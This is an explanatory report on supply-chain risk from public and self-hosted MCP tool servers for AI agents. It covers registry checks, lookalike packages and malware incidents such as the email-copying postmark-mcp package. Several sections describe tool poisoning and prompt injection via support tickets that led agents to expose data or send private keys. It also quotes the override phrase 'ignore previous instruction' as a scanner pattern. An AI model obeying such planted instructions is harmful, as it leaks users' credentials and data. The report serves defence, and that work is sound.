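# Public tool registries or self-hosted tool servers: supply-chain risk for AI agents

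## How does a tool server reach an agent, and what can it touch?

An AI agent is a language model that an application lets act as well as write. The model picks an action, ordinary software carries it out, and the model reads the result before picking the next one. That software is usually a tool server, a small program that opens files, queries a database or sends email on request. Most tool servers follow the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard that the AI company Anthropic published in November 2024. Anthropic later donated it to a foundation under the Linux Foundation, according to the Model Context Protocol blog. By July 2026, developers were downloading the protocol's main software kits close to half a billion times a month (Model Context Protocol, 2026).

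Anyone can write a tool server, and public registries list thousands of them from publishers the user doesn't know. An organisation that uses one lets somebody else's code act on its data. This exposes it to supply-chain attacks, which reach a victim through something it gets from outside, such as a software package, an update or a hosted service. Self-hosting, where the organisation runs its tool servers on machines or cloud accounts it controls, blocks some of these routes but not all.

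A firm of 300 people might want an agent to read its customers' support tickets and reply by email. The agent would need one tool server to search tickets and another to send mail. The firm has to decide whose code to use for those servers and which machines will run them.

### One call, step by step

Model Context Protocol's *Architecture* (2026) divides the work between a host application, its clients and the servers. The host is the program the employee has open, such as a chat or coding assistant. It holds the conversation, passes text to and from the model, and controls which servers may connect. The host creates a separate client for each server, and that client connects only to that server. By design, each server receives only the context it needs, and the full conversation stays with the host.

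A server describes each of its tools in a tool definition. Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026) requires each definition to include a name, a plain-language description and a schema for the inputs. The firm's ticket server might offer a tool named `search_tickets`, with the description "Find support tickets by customer or date" and two input fields. The model never receives the tool's code, so it has only the definition to use when deciding whether to call the tool and what to put in the fields.

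Suppose an employee asks the agent to answer a customer's complaint about an invoice.

1. The client contacts the ticket server. Since the July 2026 version of the protocol there is no opening handshake, and each request carries its own version number and the client's capabilities. Servers built for earlier versions still expect the handshake.
2. The client sends a `tools/list` request, and the server replies with its tool definitions.
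3. The host places the definitions in the model's context, the text the model works from, next to the employee's request.
4. The model chooses `search_tickets` and fills in the customer's name. The client sends both to the server in a `tools/call` request.
5. The server runs its code, fetches the ticket and returns it, usually as text. The host adds this result to the context and the model carries on, perhaps by calling `send_email` on the other server.

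Tool definitions and tool results both put outside text in front of the model, and language models can't reliably separate instructions from data. The Coalition for Secure AI's *Model Context Protocol (MCP) Security* (2026), a guide from an industry group with contributors from Google, IBM and Anthropic, attributes a family of attacks to that weakness. Whoever writes a tool definition can hide instructions to the model in it, which security researchers call tool poisoning. Many more people can add text to tool results, since these may include support tickets, which any customer can write. The guide cites a demonstration in which researchers planted instructions in support-ticket data that could make AI tools such as the code editor Cursor expose private database tables. The attack worked through a connected tool server that had more access than the task needed.

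As a safeguard, the Model Context Protocol specification recommends, but does not require, that hosts show users the inputs before a tool call and let them refuse it. The Coalition for Secure AI notes that hosts generally let users turn off this confirmation prompt. Even a careful user sees only the tool's name and inputs, and the server's code may do something with those inputs that the user didn't approve.

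### On the laptop or across the network

A tool server's access depends heavily on how the host connects to it. Model Context Protocol's *stdio* (2026) specifies the stdio transport, in which the host application starts the server as a process on the same machine. The two exchange lines of text through the process's standard input and output, the channels that every command-line program has.

A local tool server typically runs with the same privileges as the person who started the host. An email tool server on a support worker's laptop needs only one mailbox password, but it can open every file the worker can, including customer exports, login keys and the settings files of other tool servers. *Insecure credential storage plagues MCP* (2025), from the security consultancy Trail of Bits, describes stored credentials that a program could read with standard file access.

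Environment variables, the named values an operating system passes to a program at launch, are another common place for passwords and keys. *Exposed by Design* (Padilla, 2026) describes local tool servers as inheriting the user's environment along with the files, but whether they do inherit the environment depends on the host. The official Python kit, documented in Model Context Protocol's *stdio*, passes on only a short list of variables that its developers consider safe, plus any that the configuration adds. This precaution helps, but the configuration usually has to add the one key the server needs, and the server can still access the files on disk. Model Context Protocol's *Security Best Practices* recommends that hosts run local servers in a sandbox, an enclosure that limits which files and networks a process can use.

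A local tool server can still send data elsewhere, because "local" describes only where the code runs. A local process can open network connections like any other program, and a server that sends email has to.

An agent's client reaches a remote server at a web address. Model Context Protocol defines a transport called Streamable HTTP, in which each message is an ordinary web request to a single endpoint. The remote server cannot browse the employee's disk, but it receives the inputs of each call and any credentials the client attaches. For the firm's email tool, those inputs are the recipients and full text of every email. The server's operator can keep copies of everything the server receives.

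The operator also needs some authority over the mailbox for the tool to send mail. Official guidance forbids a server from accepting an access token (a digital pass that stands in for a password) unless it was issued for that server. This rules out relaying a token meant for the mail provider. A server that follows the rule still needs its own credential for the mailbox, which an intruder on the operator's machine could use. The Coalition for Secure AI observes that tool servers often store credentials for several services in one place, which makes them attractive targets.

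When an operator serves many customers from one system, data can also leak between customers. In May 2025, a flaw in the AI integration of Asana, a work-management service, exposed data across organisations and affected up to 1,000 enterprises, according to the coalition. The flaw was the vendor's own mistake, not the result of a supply-chain attack.

An organisation can also run a remote server for its own staff on its own network. *MCP Servers on the Internet*, by the internet-scanning company Censys, notes that developers generally intend tool servers for a single machine or a trusted network, and that the protocol does not require a login. The organisation would have to add one.

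### Two kinds of registry, one line of configuration

People often find these servers through a tool registry, which stores metadata about them but not their code. The official registry, described in Model Context Protocol's *The MCP Registry*, has backing from Anthropic, GitHub, Microsoft and the directory PulseMCP, and is still in preview. It lists each server's name, description and location, and how to start it. The code is in a package registry, such as npm for JavaScript, PyPI for Python or Docker Hub for container images (programs bundled with everything they need to run).

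A sample entry in Model Context Protocol's *MCP Registry Supported Package Types* fits the firm's case. It lists version 1.0.0 of a server titled "Email Integration", names the npm package `@username/email-integration-mcp` and sets the transport to stdio. Other entries give the web address of a remote server instead. *Same Name, Different Server* (Kraishan, 2026) collected all 72,606 version records in the official registry in August 2026 and found that 73.1% declared a package and 35.9% a remote address. These shares total 109%, so at least 9% of records declared both.

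None of those records contained a tool definition, because the registry's format has no field for one. An employee who browses the listing reads the publisher's summary of the server. The tool definitions, which will steer the model, arrive only when a client connects and requests them.

The official registry checks that a publisher controls the name it publishes under and leaves code scanning to others. Its maintainers expect commercial marketplaces to copy its records and add ratings or curation, and they want host applications to read from those marketplaces. Anthropic's *MCP Subregistry Server* documents one such secondary list. The official registry does not accept servers that only one organisation can reach, and its maintainers advise anyone who has them to set up a private registry.

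A package runner turns a listing into a running process. The setup instructions from Model Context Protocol for a server that manages files include this command:

`npx -y @modelcontextprotocol/server-filesystem /Users/username/Desktop /Users/username/Downloads`

`npx` is npm's package runner. It looks for the package on the machine, fetches it from the package registry if it is missing, and runs it. The `-y` flag skips the prompt for permission to install. The remaining arguments are the package's name and the two folders the server is supposed to work in. The server's own code restricts it to those folders. Without a sandbox, the operating system would let the process read the rest of the user's files as well.

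Python's equivalent of `npx` is `uvx`. SafeDep's *The State of MCP Registries* shows a configuration consisting only of that command and the package name `mcp-server-fetch`. Once such a line is in the host's settings, the runner downloads and executes the package in one step, with no natural pause for anyone to inspect the code. npm's *npx* documentation describes an optional version number after the package name. The file server's command doesn't include one, so the runner chooses the version.

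Some hosts shorten the process further with one-click installation. SafeDep shows an install link for Cursor that encodes the configuration, so a person cannot read it at a glance. Official guidance therefore requires these hosts to display the exact command in full and wait for the user's approval.

### Whose code, and whose machine

The npx command runs code from a public package registry on the user's laptop. The code's source and where it runs are independent choices, since the firm could run the same package on a locked-down server or write its own code and run that on the laptop. The Coalition for Secure AI likewise treats the code's origin, the place where it runs, and the resources the server can reach as separate factors in a deployment's security.

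A tool server runs either inside or outside the firm's perimeter, the boundary around the machines, networks and accounts the firm controls. A private account with a cloud provider such as Amazon or Microsoft counts as inside if the firm decides who may log in and what runs there, even though the provider owns the hardware. Company laptops are also inside, but they have their own column below because they hold so much that is unrelated to the tool.

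| Code from | Runs on a staff laptop | Runs on the organisation's servers or cloud account | Runs on an outsider's machines |
|---|---|---|---|
| A stranger | Public package started with `npx` or `uvx` | The same public package, in a container the firm operates | Remote server found in a public listing |
| A vendor | Vendor's package, installed by staff | Vendor's container image in the firm's account | Vendor-run remote server |
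| In-house | A script by one of the firm's developers | The firm's own server, shared by its staff | The firm's code, with a contractor operating it |

If the firm moves the public email package from employees' laptops to its own cloud account (the middle cell of the top row), the package can no longer read the employees' files, and the firm can restrict which other systems it contacts. But the firm is still running a stranger's code. If the author has added a line that copies every outgoing message to another address, that line will still work there unless the firm has blocked that route.

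With a vendor-run remote server, the firm controls neither the code nor the machine. This may still be a sensible choice for tickets if the firm rents its ticket system as a web service, because the vendor already holds every ticket and its tool server gives no one else access. A third party's remote server would let one more company read the tickets. The Coalition for Secure AI recommends using the vendor's own server over a third party's for the same service, and gives GitHub's server for GitHub as an example.

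A tool server that a firm runs in its own account can still answer requests from anyone on the internet. Padilla notes that developers often deploy tool servers on hosting platforms such as Vercel and Railway, which issue public web addresses and leave it to the developer to add a login. Some organisations put a gateway, a proxy that checks identity and keeps logs, between their agents and their servers.

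Servers in the in-house row still depend on outside code. An email server that the firm's developers write will almost certainly import an MCP kit and a mail library from npm or PyPI, each with its own dependencies, and an attacker who compromises one of those packages can get into the server without publishing a tool server. A customer can attack more directly, in any of the nine cells, by writing instructions to the model into a support ticket.

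## What do public registries check before listing a server?

The official MCP Registry checks who is publishing a server and, for most packages, whether the package belongs with the listing. It doesn't examine the code. The registry opened on 8 September 2025 (Model Context Protocol, 2025). It is still in preview, and its data may be reset before the preview ends, according to its documentation. By August 2026 it held 21,643 servers, according to Kraishan.

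### How a server gets into the official registry

Suppose a developer, Alice, has written an email server and wants people like the firm's support staff to find it. She first creates a file named `server.json`, which becomes the registry's record of her server. She writes all of it herself, including any arguments and environment variables that the host application should supply.

She then logs in, and her login method determines what she may call the server. If she uses GitHub, the name must begin with `io.github.alice/`. To publish under a GitHub organisation's name, she must be one of its owners. According to Model Context Protocol's authentication guide, ordinary membership used to be enough, so any member could publish or replace servers under the organisation's name.

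Alice can also publish automatically from GitHub Actions, a service that runs a project's build scripts. GitHub confirms the script's identity through OpenID Connect (OIDC), a standard for passing proof of identity between services, so she doesn't have to store a password for the registry. Developers who store a GitHub token instead take on more risk. An organisation owner's token can publish over any server under the organisation's name, and according to Model Context Protocol, everyone with write access to the code repository can by default run a job that uses it.

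To use a company name such as `com.example/email`, Alice must show that she controls example.com. She generates a pair of cryptographic keys and puts the public one either in the domain's DNS records, which direct its traffic, or in a file at a fixed path on its website. She signs a timestamp with the private key, and the registry checks the signature against the public one. The DNS method shows that she can edit the domain's records. An intruder on the web server could pass the file check, because it shows only that someone can put a file there.

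The registry next checks the package that the listing points to, to stop publishers from attaching their server's name to somebody else's package. Model Context Protocol's *Package Types* shows that this check varies a good deal by package format.

| The listing points to | What the registry looks for |
|---|---|
| An npm package | The server's name in the `mcpName` field of the package's own metadata |
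| A Python, .NET or Rust package | The server's name after `mcp-name:` in the README file |
| A container image | The server's name in a label on the image |
| An MCPB file, a ready-built bundle on GitHub or GitLab | The letters "mcp" in the download address, and a file hash in the record |
| A remote server | No proof that the publisher controls the address |

For the first three rows, a match shows that somebody able to publish the package agreed to the listing. Alice can pass this check by adding one line to her package, even if the package copies every outgoing email to her own address. The MCPB check is weaker because anyone can put "mcp" in a URL. The registry also doesn't verify the file's hash. Host applications do that before installing, which protects users if someone later swaps the file, but not if the file was malicious from the start.

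Remote servers get the least scrutiny. According to Model Context Protocol, the registry doesn't verify that publishers control the remote address they list, whichever login they use. A server named `com.example/email` could therefore send a user's messages to a machine on an unrelated domain, and several publishers can list the same address under different names. Users can compare the domain in the name with the one in the address, but this doesn't help with a name like `io.github.alice/email`, which only proves control of a GitHub account.

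Alice now submits the record, and it goes live. The documented process includes no human review at this point. Marketplaces can copy new records through the registry's public interface, and the maintainers expect them to do this about once an hour.

According to Model Context Protocol's *Frequently Asked Questions*, a publisher can't edit or withdraw a published version and has to submit any change under a new version number. The record for each version therefore stays the same, but the tool definitions that a remote server returns can still change because they were never in the record.

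### Flaws in the registry's own software

These checks depend on the registry software working properly. GitLab's *Advisories for Golang/Github.com/Modelcontextprotocol/Registry package* (2026) describes four security flaws in it, two of which affected proof of identity or ownership.

In registry versions before 1.7.6, the token for OIDC logins from GitHub Actions named MCP registries in general as its recipient instead of one particular deployment. An attacker could exploit this flaw only if a publisher first logged in to a registry the attacker ran. The attacker could then reuse the token at another registry and publish there under the victim's GitHub name. OSV's *CVE-2026-44428* (2026), an entry in a public vulnerability database, gives the flaw a low severity score of 2.1 out of 10.

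The other identity flaw affected container images. When an image's host refused a lookup because it had received too many requests, the registry software skipped the label check and accepted the listing. A publisher could then claim someone else's image. OSV's *CVE-2026-45781* (2026) rates this 3.5, also low, and lists versions before 1.7.9 as affected. The publisher couldn't alter the image this way but could mislead users about who had made it.

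One of the remaining two flaws let a publisher put script into a listing's website field, and the script would run in the browser of anyone viewing the catalogue page. The other let an outsider without an account make the registry's server send requests to private network addresses that it was supposed to refuse. GitLab gives no fixed version for either. An organisation that runs its own copy of this software has to follow the advisories and install the updates itself.

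### What the moderators remove

The registry's maintainers moderate servers lightly, after publication. In their policy, published by Model Context Protocol, they tell users to "assume minimal-to-no moderation" because a community project has limited capacity for it. They remove illegal content, malware, spam and servers that don't function. The malware ban applies regardless of the publisher's intentions, so it could also cover a researcher's demonstration.

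The registry's maintainers deliberately keep servers with bugs or security vulnerabilities listed, because their policy is to keep the registry open and let other catalogues be stricter. A firm that finds an email server in the registry therefore can't infer that nobody has reported a vulnerability in it, since the maintainers may know about one and still leave the listing up.

When the maintainers remove a server, they usually change its record's status to "deleted" and leave its metadata available to programs that read the registry. The server stays listed on a marketplace until the marketplace notices the change and drops it. The package itself stays on npm or PyPI unless that registry also removes it. The maintainers therefore ask anyone who finds a malicious server to report it to the package registry first and then to them.

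One independent measurement suggests that many broken servers stay listed despite the rule against them. *What a Random Draw from the MCP Registry Contains* (2026) drew 400 locally run npm servers at random from a census of 24,135 and tried to connect to each. Only 48.8% completed the opening handshake, while 37.5% never started and another 13.3% failed because credentials were missing. Some of the failed servers may have needed software that the test machine lacked, so 37.5% is probably an upper estimate of the share that is truly broken. That is still a large share for a registry whose policy is to remove such servers, and a server that won't start is much easier to detect than one that secretly copies email.

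### Who should scan the code?

The official registry's maintainers decided before launch to leave scanning to the package registries and marketplaces. In May 2025 Tadas Antanavicius, one of the maintainers, told the software-security company Socket that the project would at first leave source-code concerns to the package registries, since it would host no code itself. He described code scanning and defences against tool poisoning as work for later versions. The Model Context Protocol documentation now presents this division of labour as part of the design, and the future measures it mentions are against spam.

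A good argument for this arrangement is that when npm finds and removes a malicious package, everyone who installs from npm is safer, not only MCP Registry users. A second scan of the same file by a small volunteer team might add little. Separate catalogues can also serve users with different risk tolerances. A bank may want to reject any server that can run shell commands, while a developer may need one that can.

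The registry is at the start of the supply chain. *MCP-DPT* (2026), a taxonomy of defences for the Model Context Protocol, argues that once a malicious component is registered, the later layers can all work correctly and still produce an unsafe result. The host fetches the package named in the registry record, starts it as instructed and passes its tool definitions to the model, as designed.

Delegating scans to npm and PyPI also leaves gaps. Kraishan's figures imply that about 27% of version records declare no package, so npm and PyPI have nothing to scan for those listings. Even when there is a package, a scanner built to find malicious code could easily miss a poisoned tool definition, because it is ordinary text, such as an instruction for the model to read a password file.

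The maintainers' reasoning is therefore stronger for malware in packages than for remote servers or poisoned definitions, for which users depend on the marketplaces.

### What the stricter marketplaces add

Some marketplaces check tool definitions. *Registry-level MCP security*, a 2025 personal blog post by Pratik Dhanave, reports that Smithery, which both hosts and lists servers, scans each one with MCP-Scan. The scan looks for hidden instructions in tool descriptions. If it finds any, the listing shows a warning before people connect, and the server's author is notified immediately. But the warning helps only if it is read, and an agent that installs its own tools might not read it.

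PolicyLayer grades servers by what their tools can do and, for remote servers, whether they require a login. Its catalogue covers 32,000 servers, by its own count, and records whether each tool can run code, send messages, reach credentials or move money. It checks npm for new package versions every ten minutes, and PyPI and GitHub every hour, so its records can show when a server has gained a tool. The grade doesn't measure the author's honesty, so a well-made payment server could get a worse grade than a small calculator with a poisoned description.

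Anthropic reviews the servers submitted to its own directories for safety, security and compatibility, both initially and later. It can require developers to fix problems to stay listed. This gives it more control than issuing a warning or a grade would, but it requires reviewers.

| Catalogue | Main check | What can follow from a bad result |
|---|---|---|
| Official MCP Registry | Publisher's identity, and a link to the package | The registry refuses the record |
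| Smithery | Hidden instructions in tool descriptions | A warning on the listing |
| PolicyLayer | What the tools can do, and whether a login protects them | A low grade |
| Anthropic's directories | Review of the submission, repeated later | The developer must fix the problem to stay listed |

These are descriptions of procedures, mostly by the companies that run them. They don't tell a buyer how often a bad server gets through.

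### The test entry that nine of eleven marketplaces accepted

In April 2026, the security company OX Security submitted its own proof-of-concept server to eleven marketplaces to show that a harmful server could get listed, and nine accepted it. OX Security's *Anthropic design choice Exposes 150M+ Downloads and up to 200K Servers* calls the submission a "malicious trial balloon".

OX tested whether marketplaces would accept one new entry from a security company, so its results can't be used to estimate how many malicious servers they already held. Some later accounts misreported this. SoftwareSeni, for example, wrote that nine of eleven major registries "contained poisoned or malicious entries", as if OX had searched the catalogues and found criminals' servers there.

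According to a later post by OX Security, only GitHub's registry blocked the entry. Nine marketplaces accepted it, which leaves one of the eleven unaccounted for. OX advises people to install servers only from verified sources, such as "the official GitHub MCP Registry". That name is easy to confuse with the official MCP Registry, but GitHub's registry is a separate, managed catalogue. The official MCP Registry's policy refers to it as one of the places that can moderate more thoroughly.

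OX sells products that address the risks it reports, and its test used only one server. More or fewer marketplaces might have accepted a different server, and acceptance doesn't show how long the entry would have stayed listed or whether anyone would have installed it. Even so, nine of the eleven marketplaces accepted the submission, which suggests that marketplaces in general don't do the screening that the official registry leaves to them.

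### What Li and Gao found in 67,057 listings

In a larger study of listings that were already public, *A First Look at the Security Issues in the Model Context Protocol*, Li and Gao (2025) collected 67,057 entries from six registries in late June and early July 2025, about two months before the official registry opened. They chose mcp.so, MCP Market, MCP Store, Pulse MCP and Smithery from a list of 27 registries because these five were large, let visitors browse every entry and took submissions from users. The sixth was npm, where they kept only packages that had "mcp" in the name and depended on a known MCP software kit.

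This selection favours big, open catalogues, so we can't learn much about small curated ones from the results. The market has also grown since. *Understanding the Hierarchical Structure and Functional Landscape of the Model Context Protocol* (2026) gathered 414,733 marketplace records. Both totals count listings, and one server can have several.

**Takeover through abandoned accounts.** The first four marketplaces store links, and 99% of their entries lead to GitHub. If a developer deletes a GitHub account, the username becomes available to others after 90 days. An attacker can register it and recreate the repository under its old name, so that the old listing leads to the attacker's code. Li and Gao found 1,379 dead links, 212 of which pointed to GitHub accounts that no longer existed.

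A related attack exploits renamed accounts. GitHub redirects visitors from the old address to the new one, but the redirect ends if somebody claims the old username and creates a repository with the same name. Another 304 servers were vulnerable to this attack. Together the two groups made up about 1% of the 52,539 entries in the four marketplaces. Li and Gao inferred that the usernames were available because GitHub replied that no such accounts existed. They didn't take over any servers.

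The official registry's package checks would stop some careless listings, but its GitHub names also depend on usernames. The authentication guide doesn't describe any check that a username still belongs to the person who first published under it.

**Leaked tokens.** Developers could post sample settings on mcp.so to show how to start their servers, and some included their own GitHub tokens. Li and Gao found nine tokens among 5,659 sets of settings, and five still worked in July 2025. A stranger with one of the working tokens might have been able to rewrite the developer's server without changing anything on mcp.so. When the researchers repeated the search after reporting the problem, they found only one token, which had expired.

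**Confusing names.** Developers often name a server by adding "mcp" or "mcp-server" to the name of the product it works with. An attacker can exploit this by publishing `package-mcp-server` alongside a genuine `package-mcp`. On npm, Li and Gao found 408 groups of packages whose names differed only in such additions, and in 80.6% of the groups the packages had different maintainers. Most of these may be innocent, since two people can easily write a server for the same product. But an employee looking for a server for the firm's email provider would struggle to tell from the names which one to trust.

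**Vulnerable code.** Li and Gao also built MCPInspect, a scanner that looks for tools that pass their input straight into a dangerous operation. They ran it on servers from the four link-based marketplaces. One server that draws charts, for instance, handed the model's input to a Python function that runs any code it receives. Anyone who could influence the model's input could run commands on the machine.

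The scanner flagged 833 servers as vulnerable. It couldn't read all 67,057 servers, so Li and Gao base their rates on the 31,058 successful extractions. The overall rate was about 2.7%, with a low of 1.2% on MCP Store and a high of 4.4% on mcp.so.

The researchers examined 41 of the flagged servers by hand and found four false alarms, a precision of 90%. With so small a sample, the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from about 77% to 96%. They didn't measure how many vulnerable servers the scanner missed. It couldn't handle tools that a program adds in a loop, for example, and it covered only Python, JavaScript and TypeScript. A flawed server is not necessarily malicious, and the official registry's current policy would allow the flawed ones to stay.

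**Suspicious descriptions.** Li and Gao separately tested what happens once a poisoned tool definition reaches a host. They wrote an addition tool whose description told the model to read the user's private login key and include it in the tool's input. They ran attacks of this type on four host applications with up to three models each, five times per combination. In every combination, the host misused one of its built-in tools in at least one of the five runs. The models were GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. All three are well behind today's models, so the success rates may not carry over.

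MCPInspect found only 18 servers with suspicious descriptions in the public listings. Most were demonstrations published to teach people about the problem. Five others told the model to call another tool by name, which can go wrong when two servers use the same tool name but doesn't suggest bad intent. These results are only partly reassuring, because the search relied on a list of phrases such as "ignore previous instruction" and on attention-grabbing labels such as `<important>`. It would have missed an attacker who asked for a file in plainer words.

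## How have attackers used public listings?

Since at least September 2025, attackers have been planting malware where people look for tool servers. Most of it has been ordinary malicious code, and it spread because someone trusted a publisher, a familiar name, a package's dependencies or a marketplace. Security companies uncovered nearly all the known cases by studying the code, so there is good evidence of what the malware could do but much less of what it stole. In one case, theft almost certainly happened. In several others, attackers published working malware but nobody has named a victim. Researchers staged the rest to show that an attack would work.

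### The email server that copied every message

Postmark is a service that companies use to send email from their software. It had written a tool server for its customers and put the code on GitHub, but it hadn't published the server on npm. On 15 September 2025, according to The Hacker News, a developer using the name "phanpak" uploaded a package to npm with the same name as Postmark's server, `postmark-mcp`. The security company Koi, which discovered the attack, found that the developer had copied Postmark's code.

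Versions up to 1.0.15 worked as users expected. Version 1.0.16, released on 17 September, added one line of code that blind-copied every outgoing email to the developer's own address. Recipients couldn't see that address, and the agent got the usual confirmation that the email had gone out.

Koi's automated scanner flagged the change in behaviour. Koi contacted the developer, who didn't answer but deleted the package from npm. OSV then published a public malware record, *MAL-2025-47604* (2025), on 26 September. Deleting a package only prevents new installations, so existing copies could keep forwarding email until their users removed them. Postmark said it had no involvement and told users to uninstall the package, check their email logs and consider replacing any passwords or keys they had sent by email.

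According to dates reported by The Hacker News, the attacker uploaded the malicious version only two days after the first upload. That doesn't fit Koi's presentation of the case as a warning about tools that are safe for months before becoming malicious. The attacker seems to have relied more on Postmark's name and working code than on a track record. A rule against installing packages less than two weeks old would probably have blocked this one.

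npm recorded 1,643 downloads in total. That figure includes the clean versions, and npm also counts downloads by automated systems. Koi guessed that 300 organisations were affected, by assuming that a fifth of 1,500 weekly downloads were in active use and that each belonged to a different organisation. It then assumed 10 to 50 emails a day from each, which gives 3,000 to 15,000 stolen emails a day. Neither Koi nor Postmark named a victim. Anyone who sent real email through version 1.0.16 almost certainly had it stolen, since the extra line ran every time, but the number of people who did so is unknown.

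If the 300-person firm had used this package, and 20 support workers had each sent 30 emails a day through their agents, the server would have blind-copied 4,200 emails over the seven working days from 17 to 25 September. Asking staff to approve each email wouldn't have prevented this, because the server's code added the blind copy after approval.

Running the package in the firm's own cloud account wouldn't have stopped the theft either. The extra address was part of a normal request to Postmark, whose systems would then have delivered the copy. Even a network rule that let the server contact only Postmark would not have blocked the attack. Pinning the package to version 1.0.15 would have prevented it, but a firm that first installed the package on 18 September and pinned that day's version would have kept the hostile one.

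### Names that look right

The fake Postmark package had exactly the same name as the real server, but other attackers use a slightly different name. OSV's *MAL-2026-5481* (2026) describes an npm package from June 2026 called `mcp-server-postgres`, which imitated an official server for PostgreSQL databases. The official package's name begins with a scope, a prefix that only its owner can publish under, while the imitation's similar name had none. The imitation's installation script sent details of the machine to an outside address before any agent had connected. It didn't take passwords or files, so it may have been preparation for an attack or a test of who would install it.

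UpGuard (2026), a security company, analysed 18,000 settings files for Anthropic's coding assistant, Claude Code, that developers had left in public GitHub repositories. It found many nearly identical server names. Most differed only in capital letters, but some had the kinds of spelling changes that attackers use in fake names.

In a later post, UpGuard wrote that developers were already installing servers with mistyped names. But the settings files show only that people make spelling mistakes, not that anyone downloaded an attacker's package as a result. In Claude Code, the server name is usually a label that the user chooses, while a separate command or web address determines what runs, so someone who misspells the label can still be running the right server.

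UpGuard's search of the catalogues is better evidence of the opportunity for attackers. UpGuard took 43 brand names from verified servers and looked for unverified servers that used the same names. It found between 3 and 15 lookalikes for each official server, and together they made up 10–16% of all servers in the catalogues it studied. It also found nine remote servers for HubSpot, a customer-management service. All nine were receiving traffic, but HubSpot ran only one of them.

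Most of the lookalikes are probably not malicious, as with the similar npm names Li and Gao found. But a server published in good faith can still add risk. According to UpGuard, the most-used GitHub server on Smithery ran code from a personal GitHub account. Anyone who broke into that account could change a server that many developers depended on.

### The cloned Oura Ring server

A developer who doubts a tool's name might check who has contributed to the project and how many people have copied it. *SmartLoader Clones Oura Ring MCP to Deploy Supply Chain Attack* (2026), by the AI security company Straiker, describes attackers who faked these signs of a good reputation. Straiker attributes the attack to SmartLoader, a malware operation that previously targeted people looking for pirated software.

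The attackers chose a server that lets AI assistants read sleep and health data from an Oura Ring. Tomek Korbak, an engineer at OpenAI, wrote the original. Straiker describes the attack as follows.

1. Around November 2025, one GitHub account made a clean copy of the project, and four other accounts copied that copy. This made the project look popular.
2. Around December, a new account published a version with malware. It listed the earlier accounts as contributors and left out Korbak.
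3. The attackers submitted this version to public marketplaces, including MCP Market, where it appeared next to genuine servers.
4. Anyone who downloaded it and followed the setup instructions also ran a hidden script. This installed StealC, a program that steals browser passwords, login keys, cloud credentials and cryptocurrency wallets. To keep running, the malware created scheduled tasks with names that looked like Windows audio software.

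The visible source code matched Korbak's. The malware was in an extra file in the release archive, the ready-made bundle that users download. Stafford (2026) points out in *Someone Cloned an Oura Ring MCP Server and Poisoned the Supply Chain* that checking the source code alone would have missed it. Stafford is a security consultant who is building a system to verify where AI tools come from, so he has an interest in the problem, but he's right that a reviewer has to examine the files that will run.

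Straiker's researchers ran the malware under a monitoring tool to get past its disguise and matched its behaviour to earlier SmartLoader attacks, so the evidence for the malware is strong. The claim that all five earlier accounts were fake is weaker. It rests on signs such as recent creation dates and similar patterns of activity, and real developers also copy projects that interest them.

Straiker reported the findings on 5 February 2026 and said the attack had exposed thousands of developers, but it gave no count of downloads or victims. The attackers clearly attempted theft, but we don't know whether they succeeded. The official registry's identity check would have done little to stop them, because it would only have confirmed that the new account owned its GitHub name.

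### Hijacked packages, and bait with MCP in the name

An honest author's tool server can still contain malware if an attacker takes over a package it depends on. Shai-Hulud, a family of self-spreading malware, works this way. It steals developers' credentials, and attackers use any publishing tokens among them to release infected versions of those developers' packages.

A Shai-Hulud variant called Hades reached PyPI in June 2026. The software-security company Endor Labs reports in *Shai-Hulud "Hades" Wave Hits Six PyPI Bioinformatics Packages via Stolen Tokens* that on 8 June, attackers published malicious versions of six real bioinformatics packages in under a minute. They uploaded them with Bun, a program for running JavaScript, which is unusual for Python packages. Endor Labs says it quarantined all six within 30 minutes.

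Socket's *Mini Shai-Hulud, Miasma, and Hades Worms Target Bioinformatics and MCP Developers* lists 23 malicious package versions from this wave. Nine of them belonged to five packages with "mcp" in their names, such as `openai-mcp` and `langchain-core-mcp`. SC Media reports that the attackers created these packages themselves, rather than infecting tool servers that people already used, and Socket also thinks they were bait. The attackers relied on familiar names to win trust in the MCP-themed packages, whereas the six bioinformatics packages already had users who trusted them.

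This malware could run without an agent calling a tool. Some packages installed a startup file, which Python runs every time it starts. In the hijacked packages, the trigger was in a compiled component, so someone reading the Python code would have seen nothing wrong. Both methods ran a script that looked for publishing tokens, cloud credentials, login keys and the settings of AI coding tools.

The script began with a block of text about biological and nuclear weapons, apparently to make AI-based scanners refuse to analyse the rest. Socket notes that conventional scanning methods still work. One of the MCP-themed packages had the launcher but not the script. According to Socket, the attackers may have left it out by mistake, planned to deliver it through another package, or changed the launcher to fix an earlier fault.

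Attackers had stolen publishing tokens before the six packages were hijacked. I've found no named victim of the MCP-themed packages.

Attackers could use the same route to get into a server that the 300-person firm writes itself. If the firm's email server imports a mail library and an attacker steals the library maintainer's token, the attacker could publish a hijacked version that the firm's next installation brings in. Zorz (2026), in *Your pinned MCP server may not be as pinned as you think*, warns that pinning a server's own version doesn't necessarily pin the packages it depends on. A hijacked release may be available for only minutes or hours, but it can still reach anyone who installs it during that time.

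Attackers also hijack much more popular packages. Security Boulevard's *973 MCP Packages, 71% Single-Maintainer* (2026) reports that on 31 March 2026 a North Korean group took over axios, a widely used JavaScript library for making web requests, and used it to install a backdoor on developers' machines. Lorikeet Security found that the malware searched for the MCP settings files of several coding assistants, which often contain passwords and keys in plain text. GitGuardian, a company that looks for leaked credentials, found 24,008 different secrets in public MCP settings files on GitHub, and 2,117 of them still worked.

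### A flaw in a marketplace that runs the servers

Smithery runs many of the servers it lists, so users have to trust Smithery's security as well as each server's author. In June 2025, researchers at GitGuardian showed they could take control of thousands of these servers by submitting a server of their own.

To publish a server, a developer gave Smithery a code repository with a settings file that named the folder to build the server from. Smithery didn't check that this folder was inside the repository. Using a technique called path traversal, the researchers named the folder one level above the repository, and the build process gave them access to files belonging to Smithery. One file contained a credential for Fly.io, the cloud company whose machines ran the servers.

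The credential should only have given access to stored container images, but it also gave control over running machines. It covered 3,243 applications, most of which were hosted tool servers. The researchers confirmed that they could run commands with full administrator rights. They also recorded traffic to one server and found an API key a client had sent.

GitGuardian found the flaw on 10 June and reported it to Smithery on 13 June, once the full attack worked. Smithery replaced the credential the next day and completed its fix on 15 June. GitGuardian published its account in October and said it had found no evidence that anyone had exploited the flaw. The attack was therefore a demonstration, though the researchers ran it on a live service.

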